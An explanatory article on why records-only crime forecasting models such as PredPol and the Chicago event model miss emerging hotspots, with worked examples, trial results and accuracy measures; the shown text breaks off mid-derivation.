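# Distribution shift in crime forecasting: why models trained on past records miss new hotspots

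## How past crime records become a forecast, and what can shift

Crime forecasting uses statistical models to estimate where in a city crimes will happen over the coming days or weeks, usually so that police can send patrols there first. Police have always made such guesses. The algorithmic version dates from around 2009, according to the law professor Andrew Ferguson in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of a workshop. Many of the early programmes have since ended or changed, but everyday police systems now include similar predictions. The forecasts support hotspot policing, which is extra policing of small high-crime areas. Moews (2025), in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, cites a figure of 90.8 percent for the share of US police departments that use it.

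Some forecasting models use information about a place, such as its bars, housing or weather. A records-only model uses only the times, places and types of past recorded crimes. Such models can work well, for reasons that criminologists have measured in dozens of cities. But when the causes of crime move to new streets, the old records still point to the old ones, and the model has no other input to correct them. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

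### From a report to a patrol list

Suppose a robbery victim calls the police and an officer writes an incident report. The report becomes an incident record, a database entry with the type, place and time of the crime. The robbery could have gone unrecorded at two points because, as Weisburd (2015) points out in *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place*, incident reports cover only events that somebody reported and that the responding officer thought worth writing up. They include more events than arrest reports and fewer than emergency calls. The choice between these sources matters because people differ in how readily they call the police, and arrests depend on what the police were doing.

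Next, software turns the address into map coordinates, a step known as geocoding. This worked for 95 to 99 percent of incidents in the seven American cities that Weisburd studied, but for an average of about 77 percent in Tel Aviv-Yafo. Systems handle the failures differently. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, according to Seidensticker's *Konzentration und Stabilität von Kriminalität in Mikrosegmenten* (2023), the system assigns an incident to the nearest fallback point when street, house number and postcode do not fit together. That point can stand for a whole district or city. Burglaries are rarely hard to place because a burgled home has an address, unlike a robbery halfway across a park.

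The coordinates then place the crime in one cell of a grid laid over the city. An experiment in Pittsburgh used cells 500 feet on a side, a common size (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*). A model scores every cell, and the police choose as many of the highest-scoring cells as they have officers for. In Pittsburgh, that was 36 cells a week, about 0.5 percent of the city's area. Officers on each of three daily shifts were supposed to spend 15 minutes of their spare time in an assigned cell, but each cell got about 35 minutes a day instead of 45.

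By this point, the Tuesday robbery counts only as one more crime in its cell. The data no longer include whatever made that corner a good place to rob someone.

### Scoring the cells

The simplest score is a moving average, which is the number of crimes in a cell over a fixed recent window, say 12 months, divided by the length of the window. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared ten candidate methods on Pittsburgh data, and a 12-month moving average was the most accurate at finding the places where serious violence stays high.

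Kernel density estimation adds one idea, which is that a crime also counts for something in the surrounding streets. It spreads each past crime over its surroundings in a smooth hump and adds up the humps. With the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) hump, the density at a point x is

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ (1/(2πβ²)) × exp(−dᵢ²/(2β²))

where n is the number of past crimes, dᵢ is the distance from x to crime i, the sum runs over all n crimes, and β is the bandwidth, which sets how wide the humps are. A crime has full weight at its own location, 61 percent of that weight one bandwidth away and 14 percent at two.

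An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree. The kernel scores below use a bandwidth of 500 feet, place every robbery at the centre of its cell, and omit the constants, which do not affect the ranking.

| Cell | Robberies in 12 months | Moving average per month | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| B, next to A | 1 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| C, a mile from any other | 4 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
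| D, a mile from any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With enough officers for two cells, the moving average flags A and C, and the kernel method flags A and B. Suppose the next month has two robberies in A, one in B and none elsewhere. The hit rate, which is the share of crimes that fall inside the flagged cells, is then two out of three for the moving average and three out of three for the kernel method. A hit rate means little without the size of the flagged area, since flagging the whole city always gives 100 percent. Fitzpatrick and colleagues therefore plot the percentage of crimes captured against the percentage of the city flagged.

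The other common measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), evaluates the whole ranking, without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cell with a crime scored above a randomly chosen cell without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This example has four such pairs: A against C, A against D, B against C and B against D. The moving average puts B and C in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.75, while the kernel method orders all four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1. A drawback for police work is that AUC also rewards correct ordering at the bottom of the list, where nobody was going to patrol anyway.

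Both methods are slow to reflect change. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, note that density maps are static and typically do not model how hotspots come and go. Aftershock models, in which each crime temporarily raises the risk nearby, do this better. But they also rely on past records, so any of these methods will give the same score to two cells with the same crimes in and around them on the same dates.

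### Why counting past crimes works at all

Crime is concentrated in a small share of places. Weisburd compared eight cities by street segment (both sides of a street between two intersections). In the five large cities, half of all recorded crime occurred on 4.2 percent (Sacramento) to 6 percent (Cincinnati) of segments. In the three small cities, the range was 2.1 to 3.5 percent. He proposed a "law of crime concentration", which holds that for a given measure of crime and a given small unit of geography, the share of places that accounts for a given share of crime stays within a narrow band. Later work has mostly supported him. In *Crime concentrations at micro places* (2024), Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues gathered 49 estimates from 47 papers and found that a median of 4.5 percent of streets accounted for half of crime, and 1.25 percent for a quarter. The estimates for half of crime ranged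 from 1.7 to 11 percent, so it is debatable whether the band is narrow.

Part of this concentration is an artefact of counting rare events. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) gives the example of New York, which has roughly 120,000 street segments and 300 homicides a year. If every homicide happened on a different segment, there would be no concentration, yet 0.25 percent of segments would still contain all of them. The paper therefore scatters the same number of crimes over the map at random to see how much concentration chance alone produces. For all New York crime together, a quarter occurs on 1.2 percent of segments, compared with 14.8 percent in the random version. Robbery and car theft are only a percentage point or two more concentrated than chance would produce, and murder is no more concentrated, though with so few murders the test has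 little power.

A model that uses only past records needs crime to be persistent as well as concentrated, meaning that it stays in the same places from year to year. If crime fell on a different 5 percent of streets each year, last year's map would be worthless. Chalfin and colleagues give the example of a big store that moves across town. The thefts move with it, and crime stays as concentrated as before, but in a new place. They measure persistence by taking the 5 percent of street segments with the most crime in one year and calculating the share of the next year's crime that happens there. That share is 51 percent in New York and just over 35 percent in Chicago and Philadelphia.

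Those averages hide big differences between crimes. For car theft in New York the figure is 18.7 percent. For murder it is 4.4 percent, about what one would get by choosing 5 percent of the streets at random. There are far fewer murders than places on such a list, so most of the places are there only to fill it. In other cities, too, the percentage is more stable than the places that make it up. Levin, Rosenfeld and Deckard (2017), in *The Law of Crime Concentration*, found that concentration in St. Louis held steady while the segments at the top changed. *Crime Concentration and Hot Spot Dynamics in Latin America* found half of crime on 3 to 7.5 percent of segments, with some hotspots lasting and others appearing or vanishing.

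The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that some places offer more opportunity for crime, and that crime there stays high unless the opportunities change. Reinhart and Greenhouse draw this as a causal diagram in which local risk factors affect crime both last month and this month. Last month's count therefore predicts this month's even if no crime leads to another. Crimes may also set off further crimes, through retaliation or a burglar's return, and the two explanations are hard to separate using records alone. To the extent that risk factors explain the pattern, a cell's crime history is a good stand-in for causes left out of the model, as long as those causes stay where they are.

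### Chronic, temporary and emerging hotspots

A chronic hotspot is a small place where crime stays high for years, often in or beside a large commercial district. A temporary hotspot is a place where crime rises above its usual level for weeks or months and then subsides. Fitzpatrick and colleagues trace temporary hotspots to causes such as an escalating gang dispute or a run of crimes by someone passing through, and describe them as scattered widely over a city, including its residential areas. In *Longitudinal Study of Crime Hot Spots*, Gorr and Lee accounted for chronic hotspots before looking for temporary ones in 21 years of Pittsburgh reports. This order makes sense because the chronic hotspots would otherwise obscure the temporary ones.

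An emerging hotspot is a place with little recorded crime where crime has begun to rise. The term applies whether the rise fades within weeks or starts a new chronic hotspot, and at first the records look much the same in both cases.

A 12-month moving average responds slowly to an emerging hotspot. If a cell that has averaged 0.1 crimes a month jumps to 4, its average rises to about 0.43 after one month at the new level, 0.75 after two and 1.08 after three. For the first two months, it ranks below a chronic cell with a steady one crime a month, despite having four times as much crime. If the crime then stops, the average stays inflated for up to a year, and patrols may keep going there.

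A shorter window would react faster but would also be noisier. Suppose crimes arrive independently in each cell at an average rate of 0.1 a month. In any given month, about 95 of every 1,000 such cells will record at least one crime by chance, and a one-month window would rank all of them above every cell that recorded none. Longer windows average out that noise. The trade-off has no clean solution within the records, because one or two crimes in a quiet cell are weak evidence that its underlying rate has risen.

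### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a model's inputs, the recorded crime history in and around a cell, and let Y be the number of crimes that happen there next month. A forecasting model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each value of Y given X. P(X) is how often each kind of history occurs across the city. Let R be the number of next month's crimes that reach the database, which may be smaller than Y. Three kinds of change are worth distinguishing, though machine-learning researchers vary in their terminology.

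**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a city police force might take over a quiet suburb and run its existing model there, where far more cells have nearly blank histories. If cells with the same history, such as two burglaries last year, have the same risk in the suburb as in the city, each forecast remains as good as it was. Problems arise mainly where the suburb has histories that were rare in the training data, because the model's estimates for them were already unreliable.

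**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), which means the same history now leads to a different future. The store that moves across town is a clear example. Right after the move, the crime records are unchanged, so the model predicts too many thefts at the old site, which has a long record of them, and too few at the new site, which has none.

**Measurement shift** is a change in how Y turns into R. If insurers start to demand a police report number before they pay for a stolen bicycle, recorded thefts go up even though thieves take as many bicycles as before. A new rule for handling bad addresses could similarly change the map by moving incidents to or from a fallback point. In a records-only model, the distortion also passes into the inputs, because this month's R becomes part of next month's X. Within the database, measurement shift looks exactly like concept shift, since similar histories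 are now followed by more recorded crime. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs data from outside the police records, such as a victim survey or hospital admissions.

### When the cause is missing from the inputs

Concept shift can sound mysterious, as if the laws of crime had changed overnight. Often nothing of the kind has happened. Take a large group of cells with identical quiet histories. One percent of them hold a new nightlife strip and can expect 4 crimes a month; the rest can expect 0.1. The average for the group is

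0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.139

and this is the best forecast a records-only model can make for any cell with that history. Now the city relaxes its licensing rules, and the share of quiet cells with a new strip rises to 10 percent:

0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.49

The true average is three and a half times what it was, though no input has changed and the forecast is still 0.139. Nightlife strips are no more dangerous than they were, and neither are the other streets. There are simply more strips. Write Z for the presence of a strip, and the general form is

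E[Y|X] = Σ P(Z|X) × E[Y|X,Z]

where E is the expected number of crimes and the sum runs over "strip" and "no strip". The term that moved is P(Z|X), the share of cells with this history that have the cause. A model without Z among its inputs absorbs that share into its estimate of Y given X, so when the share moves, the relation itself appears to have changed. Give the model a list of liquor licences and the same event becomes covariate shift: more cells now have Z = strip, and the old estimates of 4 and 0.1 still hold. Whether a given change counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on what someone chose to feed the model.

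Retraining on fresh data would raise the forecast for every quiet cell from 0.139 to 0.49, which is correct as an average for the group but wrong for each individual cell. In 1,000 such cells, the 100 with a strip would account for 400 of the 490 expected crimes, but the model would still rank them level with the other 900. Its AUC within the group would be 0.5, the same as guessing, before and after retraining.

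This complete tie does not last. A strip with an expected 4 crimes a month will almost certainly have at least one on record after a month, and from then on its history differs from that of most quiet cells. A records-only model eventually catches up as its window fills with newer records, but until then it underestimates the strip's risk. How much that matters depends on how fast the causes of crime change compared with how fast records accumulate.

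The usual measures of accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose the forecaster covers those 1,000 quiet cells plus 50 chronic ones with 10 crimes a month each, and flags exactly the chronic 50. With strips in 1 percent of the quiet cells, it captures 500 of 639 crimes, a hit rate of 78 percent. If the number of new strips doubles, the hit rate falls to 74 percent, a drop that a police department could easily attribute to a bad month. The forecaster missed every new strip both times. A separate score for cells with little or no recorded crime would have shown this from the start.

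## Two forecasters that used only crime records: PredPol and the Chicago event model

PredPol was a company whose program, also called PredPol, told police departments where to patrol on each shift. Its model used only the date, time, location and type of past crimes, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations. The model is unusually easy to study for a commercial product because its founders published the formula and tested it in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The Chicago event model, a University of Chicago research project, also uses only a city's crime log, but it includes links between streets that may be miles apart.

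A test of PredPol in New Jersey found that fewer than 0.5 percent of its predictions matched a crime, while the Chicago model has an AUC of about 0.9. The two tests measured such different things that the figures are of little use for judging which forecaster is better, and even less for judging how either performs when crime moves.

### A background rate plus aftershocks

PredPol's model belongs to the self-exciting or aftershock family, which seismologists developed for earthquakes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into cells 150 metres (about 500 feet) on a side. The score of cell n at time t is the rate at which the model expects crimes there:

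λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω × exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over the past crimes in that cell, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. The term μₙ is the cell's constant background rate, which represents whatever makes the place attractive to offenders. The sum represents aftershocks. Each crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades. The increase totals θ over all later time, so θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. The average delay before such a crime is 1/ω.

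In an invented example, the background rate is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2, and ω is 0.1 per day. One burglary adds 0.02 to the daily rate, which triples it. This addition halves about every seven days and falls to about 0.001 crimes a day after a month.

Police records do not show which crimes were aftershocks, so the software has to estimate θ, ω and every μₙ from the list of crimes alone. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with a hidden part. Starting from a guess, it alternates between two steps until the numbers settle. The expectation step divides responsibility for each crime j between the background and the earlier crimes in the same cell:

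P(crime i set off crime j) = θω × exp(−ω(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / λₙ(tⱼ)

P(crime j is background) = μₙ / λₙ(tⱼ)

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractions of a crime and adds them up. The new θ is the total of the "set off" fractions divided by the number of crimes. The new ω is 1 divided by the average delay, with each delay weighted by its fraction. The new μₙ for each cell is the total of its background fractions divided by the number of days on record.

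Suppose a cell's only crimes in a year are two burglaries five days apart. With the invented values, the rate just before the second burglary is 0.01 from background plus 0.012 from the first burglary, or 0.022. The model therefore gives the second burglary a 55 percent chance of being an aftershock and a 45 percent chance of being background. The first burglary had nothing before it, so it counts fully as background. The cell's new background rate is 1.45 / 365, or about 0.004 a day. Since that is lower than the starting guess, the next round will give the second burglary a higher chance of being an aftershock.

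In the trials, PredPol gave a score of exactly zero to any cell with no recorded crime in the past 365 days, the window it used. Such a cell has no background fractions to add up and no past crimes to produce aftershocks. The software re-estimated everything at 4 a.m. each day, but zero remained the best fit to a blank record. A block where three bars opened last week would get the same score as a reservoir if neither had a recorded crime in that window. Some other self-exciting models also let a crime raise the risk in neighbouring cells, which gives a blank cell a small score once a crime is recorded next door, but the formula in the trials did not include this effect.

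Once crimes begin, the model can react much faster than a 12-month moving average. With the same θ and ω, a chronic cell that has one crime a month has a background rate of about 0.026 and an average score of 0.033. A previously blank cell scores about 0.023 after its first crime, still too low to overtake the chronic cell. After a second crime five days later, it scores 0.036 and passes the chronic cell's average, whereas a 12-month average would still put it at a sixth of the chronic cell's level. After ten days without a crime, its score falls to 0.016. How often new cells overtake chronic ones in practice depends on the θ and ω that the software estimates from real records.

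### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues ran two kinds of trial. In the silent tests, officers did not receive the forecasts that the researchers scored, so patrols could not prevent crimes that would have counted as hits. The algorithm and a police crime analyst each chose 20 cells per 12-hour shift. The Kent test covered 58 days in early 2013 in two divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. The Los Angeles test ran in Southwest Division from May 2012 to January 2013, with 117 days for the algorithm and 117 other days for the analyst.

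| Division | Share of land in the chosen cells | Algorithm's hits | Analyst's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 0.11% | 60 of 615 crimes (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks | 0.12% | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 1.32% | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

The algorithm's hit rate was 1.4 to 2.2 times the analysts'. It was also far above chance, since 20 random cells in Maidstone would have contained about 0.1 percent of crime. But the counts are small, and the algorithm's lead over the analysts in Kent was 34 crimes.

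The analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the task and worked mainly from intelligence about known offenders and the places they frequented. The Los Angeles analysts looked for small clusters of recent crimes, which they took as a sign of an emerging problem. They were in effect looking for emerging hotspots, and their hit rate was less than half the algorithm's. A simple map of the past seven days' crimes had a hit rate of 2.9 percent, only a little better than the Southwest analyst's.

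The algorithm, by contrast, mostly selected the same cells from day to day. In Southwest Division, it selected 97 percent of its cells again the next day, 75 percent after 15 days and 62 percent after 30. The analyst repeated 27 percent the next day and 3 percent after 30 days. Mohler and colleagues present the method as a way to follow hotspots as they change, but its selections changed so little that they probably depended mostly on the slow background term. That would also explain the accuracy, since a year of records is less noisy than a week. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which the aftershock model beat kernel density estimation, but a self-exciting model scored worst in a comparison on Pittsburgh data. Their own trial did not include a plain 12-month count, so it cannot show how much the aftershocks added.

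The field trials tested whether patrols based on the forecasts reduced crime. They covered 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions and counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. Each day, once both maps were ready, a random draw decided which one the officers would get. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Officers could choose their own tactics but were told to spend spare time in the marked cells.

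On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in those cells was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 percent. On analyst days, the apparent effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4 percent is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would usually provide, because the random draw determined which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the cells. Officers went there when they had no calls to answer, so high-crime days could leave less time for patrol, and that alone would make crime appear to fall as patrol time rose. Crime levels were similar on the two kinds of day. Foothill Division had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days, while North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The difference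 between the two estimated patrol effects is also smaller than its standard error, so the trial does not establish that the algorithm's patrols worked better than the analysts'. CrimeSolutions nevertheless describes the result as a significant reduction compared with analyst patrols, and rates the programme "Promising" on this one study. Five of the seven researchers were co-founders or advisers of PredPol.

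Mohler and colleagues did not report the trials' hits separately for cells with little or no recorded crime, so their results don't show how many emerging hotspots either side found.

### Plainfield and the problem of 80 predictions a day

PredPol took the name Geolitica in 2021. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published by the news organisation The Markup in 2023, reported a much less favourable result. The Markup had found the company's predictions for dozens of police departments on an unprotected server. It tested those for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000, because only Plainfield supplied enough data on where its officers had been. Plainfield's police also said they had never used the software to direct patrols. This makes the result easier to interpret, because when police do follow a forecast, an absence of crime may mean that the prediction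 was wrong or that the patrol prevented the crime.

Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield. The Markup removed 129 because officers had happened to visit the cell, which left 23,631. A prediction counted as correct if the police recorded a crime of the right type, in the right place, during the right shift of nearly 12 hours. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) widened the 500-foot cells to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which made a match easier. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate under 0.5 percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1 percent for burglary.

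But a perfect forecaster would also have had a low score. The software made 80 predictions a day. Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types in those 297 days, or about 1.1 a day, and never more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. A prediction can only be correct if there is a crime for it to match. With one prediction per crime, the ceiling is

336 crimes / 23,631 predictions = 1.4 percent

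In practice, the maximum possible success rate was somewhat higher because several predictions sometimes matched the same crime. For robbery and assault, 32 correct predictions matched only 20 different crimes. At that ratio, matching all 336 crimes would have produced a success rate of 2.3 percent. The 0.5 percent should therefore be compared with a maximum of around 2 percent, though most readers will assume the maximum is 100.

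The software anticipated 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 percent. This share is a better measure of the forecasts than the number of predictions, though it is fair to complain that officers cannot do much with 80 alerts for one crime. Whether 10 percent is good depends on what a simpler method would have achieved with the same number of cells. The Markup describes the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but reports no score for random cells or for a moving average.

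The test doesn't isolate distribution shift either. With so many predictions and so few crimes, the success rate would be low even in a city where crime never moved. The forecasts may have been as static as those in Los Angeles, since the 23,760 predictions covered only about 360 locations, an average of 66 each. But The Markup did not separate crimes at long-standing hotspots from crimes at new ones. If a new hotspot had produced 12 burglaries that autumn, one correct prediction for each would have raised the success rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The Markup has published its data and code, so someone could still try to separate the two groups by using the early months as history for the later ones.

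When the police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the predictions, PredPol warned them that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". Much the same problem arises on a quiet street in a busy city, where the formula has almost no recorded crimes to use.

### Linking distant streets in Chicago

Li, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism*, divide Chicago into cells about 1,000 feet across. For each cell, three daily series of ones and zeros show whether the city's log contains a violent crime, a property crime, or an arrest that day. In the Chicago model, any series can help predict any other, anywhere in the city, with a delay of up to 60 days, whereas in PredPol's formula a crime raises the risk only in its own cell.

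For each pair of series and each delay, the method builds a small predictor. It groups together recent histories of the source series that were followed by nearly the same outcomes in the target series. Suppose a violent crime in one cell is more likely after a run of burglaries in another. The chance is 30 percent on the 10 percent of days that follow such a run, and 10 percent on all other days. Without the burglary data, the best available forecast would be 12 percent every day.

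Li and colleagues measure the value of such a link by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a coin toss. In the invented example, a flat 12 percent chance has an entropy of 0.529. Taking the burglaries into account lowers the average entropy to 0.510, which removes 3.6 percent of the uncertainty. The model relies on adding up many weak links like this one.

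Most possible links are worthless. The model covers 2,205 cells and therefore 6,615 series. With 61 possible delays, from 0 to 60 days, the number of predictors is

6,615 × 6,615 × 61 = 2,669,251,725

Of these, about 62 million were useful. For each target, gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method, then weights every remaining predictor, and the forecast is their weighted sum. The influence of property crimes faded within about ten days on average, while violent crimes stayed informative for weeks. Some links reached about six miles.

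Unlike PredPol's formula, this design can in principle raise the score of a quiet cell because of events elsewhere. If crime in one district has regularly spread to another, the model can flag the second district before the first new crime occurs there. But it has to learn the link from past crimes in the target cell, and an emerging hotspot has hardly any.

Li and colleagues used a stricter test than many, training the model on records from 2014 to 2016 and testing it on 2017. They criticise the common alternative of hiding random events from the training years, because filling gaps between known events is easier than forecasting. The model forecast crimes a week ahead, and a forecast counted as correct if a crime occurred within a day of the target date. The average AUC was about 0.90 for crime of any kind and 0.87 for violent and property crime separately. With a suitable cut-off, the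 model caught a median of 78 percent of crimes, with a false-alarm rate below 20 percent.

Li and colleagues compare that 78 percent with the 10 percent or less that PredPol's algorithm caught in its trials. The comparison is unfair to PredPol, whose cells covered only 0.1 to 1.3 percent of the land. The Chicago model's false-alarm rate near 20 percent means that it flags almost a fifth of all crime-free cells and days in addition to its correct warnings, which is more than any police department could patrol. The Chicago model also benefits because a prediction counts as correct if a crime occurs within a day either side. If crimes fall at random on 5 percent of a cell's days, about 14 percent of its three-day windows contain one.

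### The cells behind the 90 percent

Before training, Li and colleagues dropped every cell with a recorded event on fewer than 5 percent of days. They did this to save computing time, because the number of predictors grows with the square of the number of cells and fitting the model already took about 200,000 hours of processor time. The remaining 2,205 cells cover about 79 square miles, roughly a third of Chicago, although some of the rest must be parks, water and airport. When the team later applied the method to seven more American cities, they again left out the cells with the fewest recorded events.

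The rule excludes almost all emerging hotspots. To meet the threshold, a cell needs recorded events on about 55 days, or 5 percent of the three training years. Suppose a nightlife strip opens at the start of the third year in a cell with almost no earlier crime. At four crimes a month, the cell has at most 48 such days by the end of that year, plus two or three from before. That is below the threshold, so the model makes no forecast for the cell. The AUC covers only the cells that stayed in, so the number of such strips in Chicago in 2017 would not affect it.

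A hotspot could also emerge in a cell that passed the threshold, for example when crime suddenly rises sharply on a moderately busy block. If the model failed there and the cell's AUC fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the average over 2,205 cells would fall by only about 0.0002.

This AUC also differs from the one in the earlier patrol example, which ranked different cells against each other. Li and colleagues calculate an AUC for each cell and average them, so theirs ranks different days in the same cell. Suppose the model gives a cell a score of 0.02 on days with a crime and 0.01 on days without, while busy cells elsewhere score between 0.3 and 0.6. The cell's AUC is a perfect 1, because days with a crime always score higher than days without. Yet a department that patrols the highest-scoring cells would never send anyone there. The average AUC can therefore be high even when scores are far too low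 wherever crime is rising, as long as each cell's scores are higher on days with a crime.

None of this invalidates the 90 percent figure, which measures how well the model predicts the timing of crimes in places that already have many of them. That is difficult and may be useful. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, the project's senior researcher, told the University of Chicago that the model could be used to simulate how a change in crime or enforcement in one area might affect others. The team has used it this way to study enforcement bias.

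### After PredPol

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Los Angeles, the site of the field trials, had already ended its contract. SoundThinking, the gunshot-detection company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. It told The Markup that it had not bought any of the prediction code. Before it closed, Geolitica had begun selling more general tools for managing patrols. San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest package, which did not include automated predictions.

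In a 2019 thesis quoted by The Markup, Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from their own training and experience. That is plausible if the software mostly flagged chronic hotspots, since officers know those places best.

Police interest in AI has since moved towards investigation, such as searching hours of camera footage, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reports in *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*. Forecasts are now often one feature of a larger system. In November 2026, Dubai's police demonstrated a live map mainly meant to get patrols to emergencies quickly. It assesses patrol coverage using incident patterns, population density and traffic, according to Khaleej Times' *AI maps guide Dubai Police patrols to emergencies, help redistribute coverage* (2026). Gulf News' *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide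 patrols in real time* reports that it also identifies crime hotspots from patterns of repeated offences. A new hotspot would therefore still need several reports before it stood out.

Researchers from the University of South Florida (USF) have been piloting a more traditional forecaster with police in Sarasota, Florida, since February 2026. They built the models from ten years of crime data. At the launch, USF said the chief and deputy chief would use the forecasts when deciding where to send officers. After a month of use, USF reported that crime was 19.6 percent lower after adjusting for longer-term trends and the season. Crime fell most in the areas that received extra patrols, and it also fell in the streets around them.

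One month in one city is weak evidence, and Sarasota's police were trying several other things. In FOX 13 News' *Sarasota police credit major crime reduction*, the department reports an 18 percent fall in crime across the city. The chief credits youth outreach, work with homeless people and especially a centre that monitors live camera feeds, which had been open for more than a year. Even if the patrols caused the fall, that would not show that the forecasts were good at finding new hotspots, because extra officers at last year's hotspots might have done just as well.

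USF planned another field experiment for autumn 2026. The researchers are working on a successor called AlphaGeo, which would add satellite and Google Street View images to the crime data. With those images, a new row of bars could change a cell's score before anyone commits a crime there.

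## Pittsburgh: why the most accurate model kept choosing the same places

In Pittsburgh, a 12-month moving average captured more serious violence than nine other models, including a self-exciting model of the kind PredPol used. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested all ten on weekly forecasts from 2013 to 2016 and counted homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault as serious violence.

The most accurate model's forecast hardly changed from one week to the next. Cells that it chose every week made up 69.6 percent of its selections. At that rate, the 36-cell list that Pittsburgh's police later patrolled would have about 25 permanent cells and 11 that sometimes changed.

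The model kept choosing the same places largely because each new week replaces only about one fifty-second of the data in its window, so a cell far above or below the cut-off cannot quickly leave or join the list. This slow turnover mostly helps, since serious violence in Pittsburgh tends to persist in the same places.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues measured the variety of each model's selections by their entropy:

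H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all selections that went to cell i. A model that spread its selections evenly over N cells would have an entropy of log₂(N), so any entropy H corresponds to an even spread over 2 to the power H cells. The moving average had an entropy of 6.38, equivalent to about 83 cells. Pittsburgh has roughly 7,000 cells of this size.

### Forecasting the rise instead of the total

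To find temporary hotspots, the team changed what the model had to predict. They trained a neural network on the difference between a cell's crime count in the coming week and that cell's own average:

D = Y − m

where Y is the coming week's count and m is the cell's average. An invented example shows what this does to the ranking.

| Cell | Average crimes a week (m) | Forecast for next week | Forecast rise (D) |
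|---|---|---|---|
| A, a bar district | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, a residential corner | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

A department that ranks cells by expected crime sends its patrol to A. If it ranks them by expected increase in crime, it sends the patrol to B, where crime is six times its usual level but still much less common than in the bar district.

The new target also changes what the network learns. Crime varies far more between cells than it does from week to week within a typical cell, so a network trained on Y can get most of its accuracy by learning which cells always have high crime. Once the team subtracts m, that knowledge no longer improves its accuracy, and the network can improve only by finding signs that a cell is about to depart from its norm. A moving average can't predict these departures because its forecast is m, so the rise it predicts is always zero.

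The network's selections had an entropy of 10.53, equivalent to an even spread over about 1,480 cells, 18 times as many as for the moving average. High entropy alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because choosing cells at random would raise it to nearly 12.8, the maximum for 7,000 cells, and capture almost no crime. A combined programme, in which the moving average picks chronic hotspots and the network picks temporary ones, captured about 1.5 percentage points less crime than the most accurate approach. The team could therefore move part of the patrol list around the city with only a modest loss in crimes captured.

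The network used slightly more information than a model trained only on crime records. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, a summary from the institution that led the work, lists the inputs as 911 calls and reports of crimes with victims, with no racial, demographic or socioeconomic data. Calls can reveal trouble that never becomes an incident record, but only after it has started. None of the inputs directly described a new bar or a gang dispute.

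### Hotspots that last a month

Speed matters because most temporary hotspots last only one month, as Gorr and Lee found in 21 years of Pittsburgh's reports of serious violence. Police often map the last few weeks of crime and assume that the hotspots on the map will continue. Gorr and Lee concluded that this does not work for temporary hotspots, which have usually gone by the time they are on the map. Police would have to forecast them before they appear.

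Some hotspots last a little longer. *The Next Step* (Reinhart and Nagin, 2017) describes a run of robberies between mid-November 2012 and mid-January 2013 in Squirrel Hill, one of Pittsburgh's lower-crime neighbourhoods. The robberies clustered in the neighbourhood's commercial centre, which is surrounded by affluent residential streets. Reinhart and Nagin use the case to argue that forecasting models should represent the formation and disappearance of hotspots as well as their location.

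How long would a moving average take to put such a place on a patrol list? Let the window be W months. A chronic cell has a steady a crimes a month, and a new cell goes from none to b crimes a month. After t months, the new cell has bt crimes in the window, while the chronic cell has aW. The new cell therefore overtakes when

bt > aW, or t > aW/b

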